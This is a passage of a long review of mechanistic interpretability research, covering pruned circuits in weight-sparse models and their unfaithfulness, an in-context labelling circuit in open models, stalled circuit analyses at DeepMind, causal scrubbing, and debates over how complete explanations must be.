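All the circuit sizes depend on the pruning method. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) reports a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and pruned them on three tasks. On two of these, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller.

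The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found that they could misrepresent the model. The simplest task was to continue "when mia was at the park," with "she" and similar sentences about boys with "he". Drori replaced the right answers with arbitrary ones, "when" for girls and "is" for boys. Training would not teach a model this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with a loss below 0.05. The real task needed about 10 nodes. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but a researcher who saw only the 30-node circuit could take its small size and low loss as evidence that the model follows the arbitrary rule.

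Pruning also changed what some parts of the circuits for real tasks did. In the original model, one head found the name by attending strongly to it from the last token. The pruned circuit omitted this step because it had no query or key nodes for the head, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the head's remaining value nodes responded strongly only to names, so the average over all tokens carried little except the name's gender.

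Another node was active on male names in the original model and on female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned model. A third node separated questions from statements only after pruning. Anyone who labelled these nodes from their activity in the pruned model would give them roles they don't have in the original.

Drori's last test used a simplified version of the indirect-object task, with sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In every prompt used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. For "when leo went to the shop, samuel urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

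The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender ones, so it must mostly use the first rule. Drori ran the pruning search 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they were following the second rule.

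This test is weaker evidence that pruning creates mechanisms than the nonsense task is. The two rules give the same answers on the pruning prompts, just as the rival XOR subcircuits do on the four ordinary inputs. The original model may also use the second rule to some extent, which would fit its slightly lower score on same-gender prompts. Pruning could then have isolated a minor mechanism instead of creating one. Either way, the circuit would have misled someone who used it to predict the model's answers.

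### How a search can build what it finds

Gao and colleagues defended mean ablation partly by arguing that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That seems right for a set of nodes chosen at random. But a pruning search tries many sets and keeps one that performs well, so it can select one of the rare sets for which the unusual activations help.

In a reply to Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition describes one way this can happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three nodes contribute 2, 1 and −3 to the logit of "when" after a girl's name, and nothing after a boy's name. In the full model these contributions add up to 0, so the name's gender has no effect on this logit. If a search removes only the third node, the total becomes 3 for girls and stays at 0 for boys, so the remaining nodes appear to implement the nonsense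 rule. A search over thousands of nodes has an enormous number of such combinations to choose from.

The final normalisation step, which also causes some self-repair, is a second way that a pruned circuit can come to seem sufficient, because it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose that 20 nodes each add 0.5 in the direction of the right answer and that the stream has size 20. After division, their combined contribution is 10 / 20 = 0.5. A circuit that keeps only two of these nodes contributes 1 before division, but if pruning has also shrunk the stream to size 2, the result is again 0.5. The two nodes seem sufficient, although they supply only a tenth of the effect in the full model.

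Drori confirmed that the final stream was smaller in the pruned models and tested this explanation by fixing the divisor at its value from the original run. In the example, the two nodes would then contribute only 1 / 20 = 0.05. Circuits on the real tasks became much larger, but not reliably more faithful. On same-gender prompts, they did better than before in the larger model used for this test but worse in the smaller one.

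Gao and colleagues make another adjustment that could have a similar effect. After pruning, they fit a scale and a shift to the final logits, so a circuit that only slightly favours the right token can still reach a low loss. They say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

Drori concluded that the flaw is in the pruning algorithm, not in training with few weights. The experiments also do not directly test the published circuits for Python. Drori set discarded nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 nodes. The correct predictions about long lists also show that the bracket circuit describes something in the unpruned model.

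*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of pruned circuits, in models from both Gao's group and Drori. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an interpretable role, far more than in dense models, which gives some support to sparse training.

### Ablation by an adversary

The reply to Drori's post also proposed a fix, in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, instead of ablating them all, to make the loss as high as possible. In the nonsense-rule example, the adversary would leave the third node running, so the total would return to 0 and the circuit would fail. The circuit also can't rely on a shrunken residual stream, because the adversary can restore the stream's normal size by leaving other nodes running.

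If the adversary could choose a different set of nodes for every prompt, it could make even a faithful circuit fail by exploiting random noise. The proposal therefore limits it to one set for a whole batch of prompts. A version that takes less compute ablates random subsets of the discarded nodes, which would catch many accidental cancellations but could miss rare ones.

These ideas come from work on parameter decomposition, which starts with an ordinary trained model and rewrites each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

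W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input points in one direction, v, and writes that amount in another direction, u. Ideally, the model needs only a few pieces for any given input, although it needs all of them across its full range of inputs. The pieces add up to the model's own weights, so no second network has to imitate the model.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method of this kind, but the method needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with a method that trains the pieces using random ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) uses an adversary instead of random ablations.

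The researchers applied this latest version to a small language model, including its attention layers. The pieces they found in those layers typically spanned several heads, which is another reason to doubt that single heads are the natural units of a circuit. They consider the approach more or less ready for larger models. But careful testing is still necessary, since the reply to Drori reports similar problems from pruning graphs built from such pieces.

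### A test bed with known neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) presents a different kind of sparse model as a test bed for interpretability methods. The model has dense weights but sparse activity. Each of its five MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active fire on each token. A neuron can therefore have many connections, as in an ordinary model, but has to specialise.

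The researchers trained the model on short children's stories. They had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 100 neurons based on the texts that activated it most, and then use the description to pick out other texts on which the neuron fired. GPT-4o-mini was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss on the stories and 50% for guessing.

The main circuit concerns the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which the model continues with "eat" at a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons reproduced 95% of that probability with all other MLP neurons set to zero. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", one represents hunger, and later ones promote verbs, especially "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.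 Removing the 11 neurons from the full model cut the probability of "eat" to a fifth, while removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect.

Across 16 prompts, 15 circuits reached the 95% target with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. Some of the smallest circuits left out much of what the model was doing. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to produce "mirror", but removing them left 90% of the word's probability, so other neurons must be able to produce the same answer.

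Korznikov and colleagues also used zero ablation and searched for neurons that reproduced the model's probability, so Drori's criticism may apply to these circuits too. Their search was more constrained, because at most eight neurons per layer fire on each token. If each word in the prompt about Jack is one token, at most 400 neurons are active, counting each position separately. That still leaves many to choose from, and the researchers did not try a nonsense task or an adversary. The attention layers also kept running, so the 11 neurons don't explain how information moves between words.

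The test bed is more useful for comparing tools that learn features. In most models, nobody knows what the correct features are, but here the output of an MLP layer is by construction a sum of contributions from eight known neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer and gave both tools the right number of features and level of sparsity. They compared each real neuron's output direction with the closest direction that each tool had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.46 for the autoencoder, where 1 is a perfect match.

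This supports the view that imitating a computation reveals more about it than reconstructing its output does. But the transcoder did not recover the neurons exactly, even in a case designed to suit it, and the experiment did not include the cross-layer transcoders that Anthropic used for Haiku.

The researchers also trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Most of the activity associated with one sparse neuron was concentrated in about 20 dense neurons, while a typical dense neuron drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined signals that led to words for body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. The superposition hypothesis predicts this kind of mixing.

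## Learning a labelling rule from examples in the prompt

Language models can pick up a rule from a few examples. Suppose a prompt contains lines such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo", and ends with "I would not go back to that place ->". The model answers "bar", although nothing in its training linked that word to complaints. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model's weights do not change.

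*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a circuit for this kind of labelling in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, three ordinary open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Gao and Gao are not the OpenAI group that trained weight-sparse transformers. Their account builds on several earlier ones.

### Induction heads and their rivals

The oldest candidate for the mechanism is the induction head, which continued "Mr D" with "urs" in the Dursley example. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit.

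Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of any size. Their evidence was strongest for small models without MLPs, where ablating these heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models, they had mainly correlations and examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one induction head also handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. The head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines in the same category as the current one.

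*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) instead measured accuracy after ten examples of a task, in 12 models. By this measure, function vector heads mattered most. The output of these heads carries information about the task, and patching it into the model's activations on a prompt with shuffled labels helps restore the right answer. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, as long as the top function vector heads were left intact. Many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

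Neither study explains how a model combines its examples. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) proposed that the model encodes each text, merges the encoding into the label that follows, and then retrieves labels whose texts resemble the query. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) objected that ablating these steps had shown that they matter, but not that they are sufficient. They tested a similar circuit in Gemma-2 2B that processed each example separately. It kept at least 85% of the model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming capital cities. Circuits with added links between the examples recovered at least 90% on every task when the prompt had ten examples.

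### A memory at the label tokens

In Gao and Gao's account, each label token works like an entry in a lookup table. About twenty heads in the middle layers attend from the label back to its sentence and write the sentence's class (here, praise or complaint) into the label's residual stream. This class serves as the entry's key, and the label's identity as its value. At the final arrow, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the new sentence's class with these keys and copy the labels whose keys match. These heads resemble induction heads, but they match on a class instead of a repeated token.

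To test this, Gao and Gao made pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and copied keys or values at the label tokens from one prompt into a run on the other. They measured the margin, the log probability of the right label minus that of the other. A margin of 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) means the right label is about seven times as likely as the other. The table gives the change in Qwen's margin when they patched only the eight heads that separate the classes most sharply.

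| Difference between the prompts | Keys patched | Values patched |
|---|---|---|
| "foo" and "bar" exchanged throughout | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence replaced by one of the other class | −0.55 | +0.10 |

As the account predicts, swapping the labels lowers the margin through the values, and changing a sentence's class lowers it through the keys. In a control, replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by 0.08 nats, and no patch from that prompt moved it by more than 0.06. The stored key therefore seems to carry the class and little else about the sentence that affects the answer.

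*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows why such a control matters. Quirke found a head in another Qwen model that seemed to handle the addition of clock times. Ablating it together with four others damaged the answers, and restoring its activation repaired most of the damage. Copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21. But copying from another prompt with the same operation as the target raised the corresponding log probability by 1.34, so the patch was not specifically transferring the addition operation.

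The figures for larger groups of heads are less clear. In Qwen, changing one sentence's class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and patching layers 21–29 at the label tokens reproduced 2.35 nats of that drop. In their text, Gao and Gao attribute the 2.35 to keys, but their table of effects lists it under keys and values together. The effect was also much smaller in Llama, where changing the sentence's class moved the margin by only 0.23 nats.

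Further evidence comes from rules that the model cannot learn from examples, such as whether a word has an even or odd number of letters. When the researchers wrote the missing class into the label tokens and the query by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The later steps can therefore use class information that the model did not produce itself. The circuit does not cover how the model works out a sentence's class.

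### A repeated label opens the lookup

Qwen gives the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. Gao and Gao trace this improvement to a signal that some label in the prompt has occurred twice. Sixteen heads in the early layers attend from a label to earlier copies of it, and later heads pool this information into one direction in the residual stream at the final arrow.

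The signal works through a general property of attention. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to look up still has to attend somewhere. In these models it attends to the first position in the prompt, called the attention sink. Gao and Gao write the share of attention that goes to matching labels as

share = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S)

where N is the number of labels, n is the number that match, L is the attention score of a matching label, S is the score of the sink, and r covers all other positions. Labels that do not match have a score of 0 and so count as 1 each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two of four labels match, e^L is 4, r is 2 and e^S is 20. The share is 8 / (8 + 2 + 2 + 20) = 25%. If the repeat signal lowers S by 2.3, e^S falls to 2 and the share rises to 8 / 14 = 57%.

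In prompts with no repeated label, adding the signal at its natural strength lowered the sink's score relative to the matching labels' score by 1.75 to 3.65 in three prominent heads. Adding random directions of the same size changed it by at most 0.2. But when the researchers removed the signal from the query inputs of twenty of the lookup heads, the gain in margin shrank by only a quarter to a third. Most of the signal's effect therefore takes another route, possibly through other heads that each respond to it weakly.

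The gate also differs between models. When no label repeated, Qwen still produced a label on 10% of prompts and Llama on 67%. Ablating the early heads that detect repeats changed the signal in all three models, but the answers changed as predicted only in Qwen.

To find out why a model would develop such a gate, Gao and Gao trained small transformers on an artificial version of the task. None of the first six developed one, because looking up a label was always correct. They then changed the training data so that the answer was unpredictable unless some label had repeated. Four of five new runs learned the task, and all four developed a gate. This makes the explanation plausible for the pretrained models too, although ordinary text differs greatly from the artificial data.

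### Sixty per cent or more than the whole

Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads they had named are enough. At the final arrow of each prompt, they kept those heads and the late MLPs and replaced the output of every other head with its output on another prompt that used the same labels. The table gives Qwen's resulting margin in nats, calculated from the changes they report.

| Heads kept | Labels "foo" and "bar" | Labels "zorp" and "quil" |
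|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set, about as large as the 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao summarise the result for 79 heads as about 60% of the margin. The 189 heads produce more than twice the model's margin. Their faithfulness score F is about 2.3 when the baseline is the run without any heads, so the heads left out must on balance oppose the right answer.

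How the heads were selected helps to explain this. The additional 110 came from a search using labels with meanings of their own, such as "animal" and "food". Most of them qualified because removing them lowered the margin, so heads that oppose the right answer were more likely to be left out. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the lookup happens. It is complete in the sense that the remaining heads in those layers are not needed for a high margin, but a complete account of the model's behaviour would have to include the heads that lower the margin.

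The test also covers only the final arrow. All heads keep running at the label tokens, so the test does not show whether the named heads are enough to build the memory. If the examples exchange information there, as Bakalova and colleagues found on some tasks in Gemma, that exchange continues. The scores are average margins, so they do not show whether the 189 heads would reproduce the model's mistakes. The indirect-object circuit mostly failed to reproduce its model's mistakes.

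The choice of replacement values had a large effect, as it did for GPT-2. When the replacements were average activations from ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random ones. An early version of the test took the replacements from the same sentences with a different pair of invented labels, which revealed the right mapping. Fixing this error changed the result for 79 heads on "foo" and "bar" from 0.49 nats above the intact model to 0.28 below it.

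### A job shared among many heads

Removing twenty of the lookup heads together lowered Qwen's margin by 0.74 nats, but removing any one of them lowered it by at most 0.09. Removing twenty random heads raised it by 0.02. Another 24 heads reduce the score of the label that appeared most recently, somewhat like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Removing them raised the margin by 1.39 nats and left the model biased towards the latest label. In Llama, removing any single head in the upper layers changed the margin by at most 0.12 nats, but removing the 24 whose outputs most reduced the right answer's score raised it by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for random heads. A search that tests one head at a time and discards small effects could miss both groups.

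Gao and Gao attribute the large size of the groups to the limited strength of each head's output. No head in Qwen directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. When they changed the class of the query, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change in the answer and 46 for 80%. This rules out a single head that writes the whole answer, but a single head could still control the answer by influencing other heads.

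Gao and Gao tested whether the model needs many lookup heads only for the strength of their combined output. Removing 17 of the 20 heads lowered the margin by 0.89 nats for "zorp" and "quil". Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced that drop only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. Gao and Gao conclude that the removed heads carry information that the other three lack, but leave open why training distributed the work across so many heads.

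The researchers therefore describe each group of heads by the direction it reads or writes, rather than by what each head does. For a given task, the heads that store the class all write along roughly one direction, whichever label follows. This description is in terms of features and treats the heads as interchangeable. It is much shorter than 189 separate explanations, and it can remain accurate when different heads perform the same function in another model. But it weakens the evidence for any individual head's role. For example, removing six heads that the researchers had identified as storing the class did no more damage than removing six random ones.

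The circuit's 189 heads are about 16% of the 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-4B, a slightly smaller share than the 26 of 144 in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. By that measure, the circuit is still sparse. Some steps also rely heavily on a few heads, such as the two that carry 40% of the effect of changing the query's class. But a person who examines the other heads one by one can't expect each to be necessary. Gao and Gao did not run the weaker minimality test that Wang and colleagues used, which removes a head after first removing others.

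### Failed predictions and untested cases

The attention formula fitted most heads on prompts with 12 examples and also predicted their attention fairly well when each class had only one example. It failed on prompts with 18 examples, where the median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama. The researchers had required it to be below 0.07. Each head gave a nearly fixed total amount of attention to matching labels, however many there were. For example, one head gave them 0.18 of its attention when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine, whereas the formula predicts a larger increase.

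Gao and Gao also predicted that training on prompts with many examples would strengthen the heads that oppose the latest label, since a bias towards recent labels does more harm in such prompts, but the heads' effect stayed about the same. They expected that removing the seven late heads with the largest direct contributions would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It fell by 0.16, with an error range that included zero.

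The circuit covers the influence of the examples on Qwen's answers, but not the influence of the labels' ordinary meanings. When animal sentences were labelled "animal" and food sentences "food", Qwen's margin was 5.4 nats. Swapping the two labels reduced it to 0.35 nats. Half the sum of these margins, about 2.9 nats, comes from the examples, and half the difference, about 2.5 nats, comes from the labels' ordinary meanings.

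Gao and Gao limit their account to two classes, short sentences, one-token labels and at most twelve examples, and they exclude instructions and long tasks. They found similar groups of heads in Qwen models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the heads from the base version of Qwen3-4B still accounted for much of the labelling in the version trained to follow instructions. These results come from a new preprint that no independent group has replicated. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* traces a three-stage circuit for a related ability, applying abstract rules to arbitrary tokens, in three model families, but it does not test the labelling circuit.

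## Stalled attempts and the dispute over reverse engineering

Most published circuits come from attempts that succeeded, at least by their researchers' own tests. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described two attempts that stalled. In one, they found the attention heads that performed the task but could only partly explain what information the heads used. In the other, they narrowed a behaviour down to five layers but could not work out how the neurons in those layers produced it.

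### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark with subjects from high-school biology to accounting. To answer, a model has to work out which option is right and then name its letter. Chinchilla gave the right letter 68% of the time and a version with 7 billion parameters 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller model also failed when the question required no knowledge and only asked which option repeated a given word. They therefore limited their study to the step from the right answer to its letter.

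The researchers started at the output and calculated how much each component directly raised the logit of the right letter relative to the other three. Of Chinchilla's 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. When the researchers ran the model on one question and patched in these 45 components' activations from a second question, the model recovered most of its normal performance on the second question's answer.

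The most interesting components were the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter in front of the right option and copy it to the output. Their queries use information about the right option that other heads bring to the last token. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the queries and keys represent position in a list, so that a query for the third item matches the key of the third label. They compressed the queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions.

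If the heads used only list position, they should work equally well with other labels. Changing the separators between options, or removing the introductory sentence, made little difference. But when random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and the heads did not seem to contribute. For the new labels, the keys and queries pointed in roughly the same directions as for A to D but were weaker.

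Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the heads combine a fairly general feature for list position with something specific to the letters A to D. This may be because the model saw many lists labelled A, B, C, D in training and few labelled X, P, B, G. They wrote the heads' operation as a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that names such as "item number" were correct only to a first approximation. A reader could not use the code to work out how the heads respond to options labelled 1, 2, C and D. The study therefore supports a claim about where the computation happens much better than one about the algorithm.

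### Looking up an athlete's sport

A team at Google DeepMind led by Neel Nanda chose a task that depends on memory. The open model Pythia 2.8B completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The team narrowed the part of the model that recalls this fact to five consecutive MLP layers. These layers take as input the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, and their output indicates baseball, basketball or American football. This simplified model gave the correct sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set, so the team had located the lookup quite well.

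Adding the two names together creates a difficulty. Any linear function f of the sum satisfies

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

A linear detector that gives high scores to the two real basketball players must therefore also give a high score to at least one of the mixed-up names. To avoid this, the layers have to respond to combinations of names. A single neuron could do so by computing

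ReLU(michael + jordan − 1)

where each term is 1 if that name is present and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 if either name is missing.

Experiments contradicted the team's first hypothesis, that many neurons do this independently, each converting certain names into everything the model knows about those people. Cutting the connections between the five layers damaged performance, so later layers depend on earlier ones. Different facts about Jordan relied on mostly different neurons. In the neurons that wrote the answer, typically only about 23% of the response to the combination of names arose in the neuron itself, and the rest came from earlier layers.

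Under the other hypothesis, "hash and lookup", early layers would scramble each full name so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer looked alike, and later layers would match the scrambled names to sports. Pure scrambling would hide the sport until the lookup began, but the team could decode it earlier, with accuracy that rose fairly steadily from layer to layer. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which they should not do if they scramble all names alike. The early layers did break up much of the linear structure, so a weaker version of the hypothesis may be right, but the team found that version extremely hard to falsify.

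After six or seven person-months, the team concluded that there might be little more to find. No rule links people's names to their sports, so the model has to store each fact separately, and nothing in training particularly favours storing them in a readable way. The team recommended treating these layers as a black box and studying how later layers use the facts. This explanation is plausible, but the team would have failed in the same way if it had lacked the right technique. It acknowledged that it could not rule this out, and that 1,500 athletes are few compared with five layers of about 10,000 neurons each.

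### Testing a whole explanation at once

Researchers often test the links in an explanation one at a time. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead gives the whole explanation one score. In a single run, it makes every activation swap that the explanation treats as harmless, then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

Suppose a small network has to answer "yes" if either of two numbers is greater than 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6), A's activation can be replaced with its activation from a run on (8, 0), because 8 is also greater than 3. B's can come from a run on (1, 9), and C's from a run on any input. The procedure works back from the output, repeating the swaps for whatever feeds into A and B.

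Redwood Research applied this to induction in a two-layer model without MLPs, using web text on which induction was likely to help. The usual explanation of induction heads recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers then revised the explanation to let an induction head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, to let its queries and values use some information from the first layer, and to account separately for three heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The revised explanation recovered 86%.

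More detailed explanations tend to score lower because they permit more swaps. For a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced, the score fell from 88% to 72% when the researchers specified more of the steps. A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. The method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it can overrate an explanation that ignores components working against the right answer, such as GPT-2's negative name movers.

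Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, later wrote that the method's main contribution had been negative results, which led the group to abandon interpretability a few months afterwards. He suspected that other researchers had been slow to adopt it partly because it makes their explanations look bad. He thought nobody had yet produced a very faithful explanation of a model that was not a toy. Another researcher replied that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under causal scrubbing. This is consistent with Shlegeris's view, since that explanation is of a one-layer toy network.

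### How much is left over

Ryan Greenblatt, who also worked on causal scrubbing, drew a broader objection from these results in a written debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). He argued that an explanation can account for most of a model's performance and still leave out everything that makes the model capable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that simple word statistics predict text with a loss of 7.0, a weaker model with a loss of 2.1, and a stronger model with a loss of 2.0. The weaker model achieves 98% (4.9 / 5.0) of the stronger model's improvement over word statistics. An explanation of the stronger model that recovers 90% of that improvement has a loss of 2.5, worse than the weaker model's, so it may not explain anything that the stronger model does better. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered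 less than 98% would perform no better than GPT-3.5. He therefore suggested a threshold of about 99% for large models, though he described his calculation as rough.

Current explanations are far from this. Nanda's best example was the head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copied tokens. The general description recovered 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text, and a more specific one recovered 30–40%. Shlegeris replied that he would not call 30–40% a complete explanation. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Chinchilla study, conceded in a comment that it was hard to reach 99% with a sparse circuit, even on a single behaviour.

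Nanda found the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 compelling, but he doubted that a useful explanation needs to reach 99%. GPT-4's advantage probably comes from a limited number of cases that it gets right and GPT-3.5 gets wrong, and researchers could study those directly. Ablation also puts a model into unusual states, so some of the lost performance may come from the test rather than a missing mechanism. More generally, he thought that explaining an important part of a computation, or its gist, could be enough.

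How much the unexplained part of a model matters depends on the claim. To show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its developers, researchers have to explain nearly all of it, because the mechanism could be in the part they haven't explained. They need to explain far less to show that Haiku uses a representation of Texas to find the state's capital. Greenblatt thought that even successful reverse engineering would probably not provide strong evidence against deception, although finding evidence that a model *is* deceptive could be much easier.

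Shlegeris proposed an experiment to test Nanda's hope. Researchers would choose a task at which a large model is much better than a small one, work out how the large model does it, and add that explanation to the small model. If the small model closed 80% of the performance gap, the explanation would have captured something that only the large model could do. Nanda was interested but not very optimistic. Greenblatt thought it would be much harder than anything the field had achieved.

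### Whether a short explanation can exist

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more general argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is more than a billion times smaller. If so short a description captured the model's behaviour, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule.

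This is a strong argument against a short explanation of an entire model, but few circuits in the literature are meant to explain an entire model. A short explanation of how a model adds two numbers does not have to cover the model's knowledge of chemistry or French. A long explanation can also be useful if its parts are separate enough for people to consult one at a time, as programmers do with large programs.

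Hendrycks and Hiscott have a stronger argument about exceptions. They say that much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and that a compressed explanation drops these cases first, though they are often the dangerous ones. The indirect-object circuit fits this description well, since it reproduces few of GPT-2's mistakes. The fact-lookup study also supports them, because it attributes its failure to the lack of any general rule.

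They also point to the field's record, which they describe as a series of exciting results that did not last. One of their examples is the Chinchilla analysis, which took months and identified components that did worse after a slight change of format. The criticism about format is fair for the change to random letters, but other changes made little difference. Hendrycks favours representation engineering, which uses patterns of activity across many neurons to monitor or change a model's behaviour. AI Frontiers calls this approach "top-down" because it begins with high-level properties of the model. The term can also mean starting with a task and searching for its circuit.

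### Stories after the fact and convenient tasks

Critics also charge that researchers find active components and then make up a story to fit them. In the fact-lookup study, one neuron responded more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes, and ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. On news articles it responded mostly to baseball and some other sports, but on Wikipedia it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader suggested that the neuron might count against American football, which has no goalkeepers. That could be right, but such an explanation is easy to think of once the exceptions are known, and this one does not cover "External Links".

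The same team described how it had misread one of its experiments. The team removed from each athlete's representation everything in the directions spanned by the other athletes, and found that the baseball neuron could still pick out baseball players slightly better than chance. This excited one researcher because it suggested that the model looks up each athlete individually. The team later realised that the procedure could leave some shared "plays baseball" information behind, so both of its explanations predicted the result.

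Readable features may also describe the data better than they describe the computation. In the comments on the 2023 debate, Lucius Bushnaq, who works on parameter decomposition, gave the example of a model that draws animals. Its early layers set fifty quantities, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw whatever these specify. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because those combinations are common in the data. Yet the later layers would draw a unicorn just as readily, given the right values for the fifty quantities.

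Sam Marks, the lead author of the work on agreement circuits, replied with a partial check. He and his collaborators had trained autoencoders on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights, and most of the resulting features had no obvious meaning. Features from the trained model seemed much easier to interpret, so they must reflect something the model learned. But the check doesn't settle Bushnaq's case, since his imaginary model is trained too. Correct predictions of new behaviour are better evidence that an explanation describes the computation, as when OpenAI's researchers predicted which lists their weight-sparse model would close wrongly.

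The charge that researchers choose easy tasks is largely true, and they often say so. Lieberum and colleagues used six MMLU subjects in which Chinchilla did particularly well, assuming this would make the circuit easier to find. Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object task appealing because a simple algorithm solves it. Starting with easy cases is sensible in a new field, but the success rate on them is weak evidence of how well the approach would explain other behaviour. The fact-lookup team deliberately chose a task it expected to involve many neurons in superposition, and its attempt mostly failed. One failure is not much to generalise from, but the critics would have predicted it.

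Anthropic's researchers, who got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they traced, accept some of this. They argue that researchers can still discover a partial mechanism without guessing it beforehand, and then test it in the original model, as in the swap of Texas for California. This is a better reply to the demand for completeness than to the charge of selection, because it doesn't explain how the model handles the other prompts.

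### Judging methods by useful tasks

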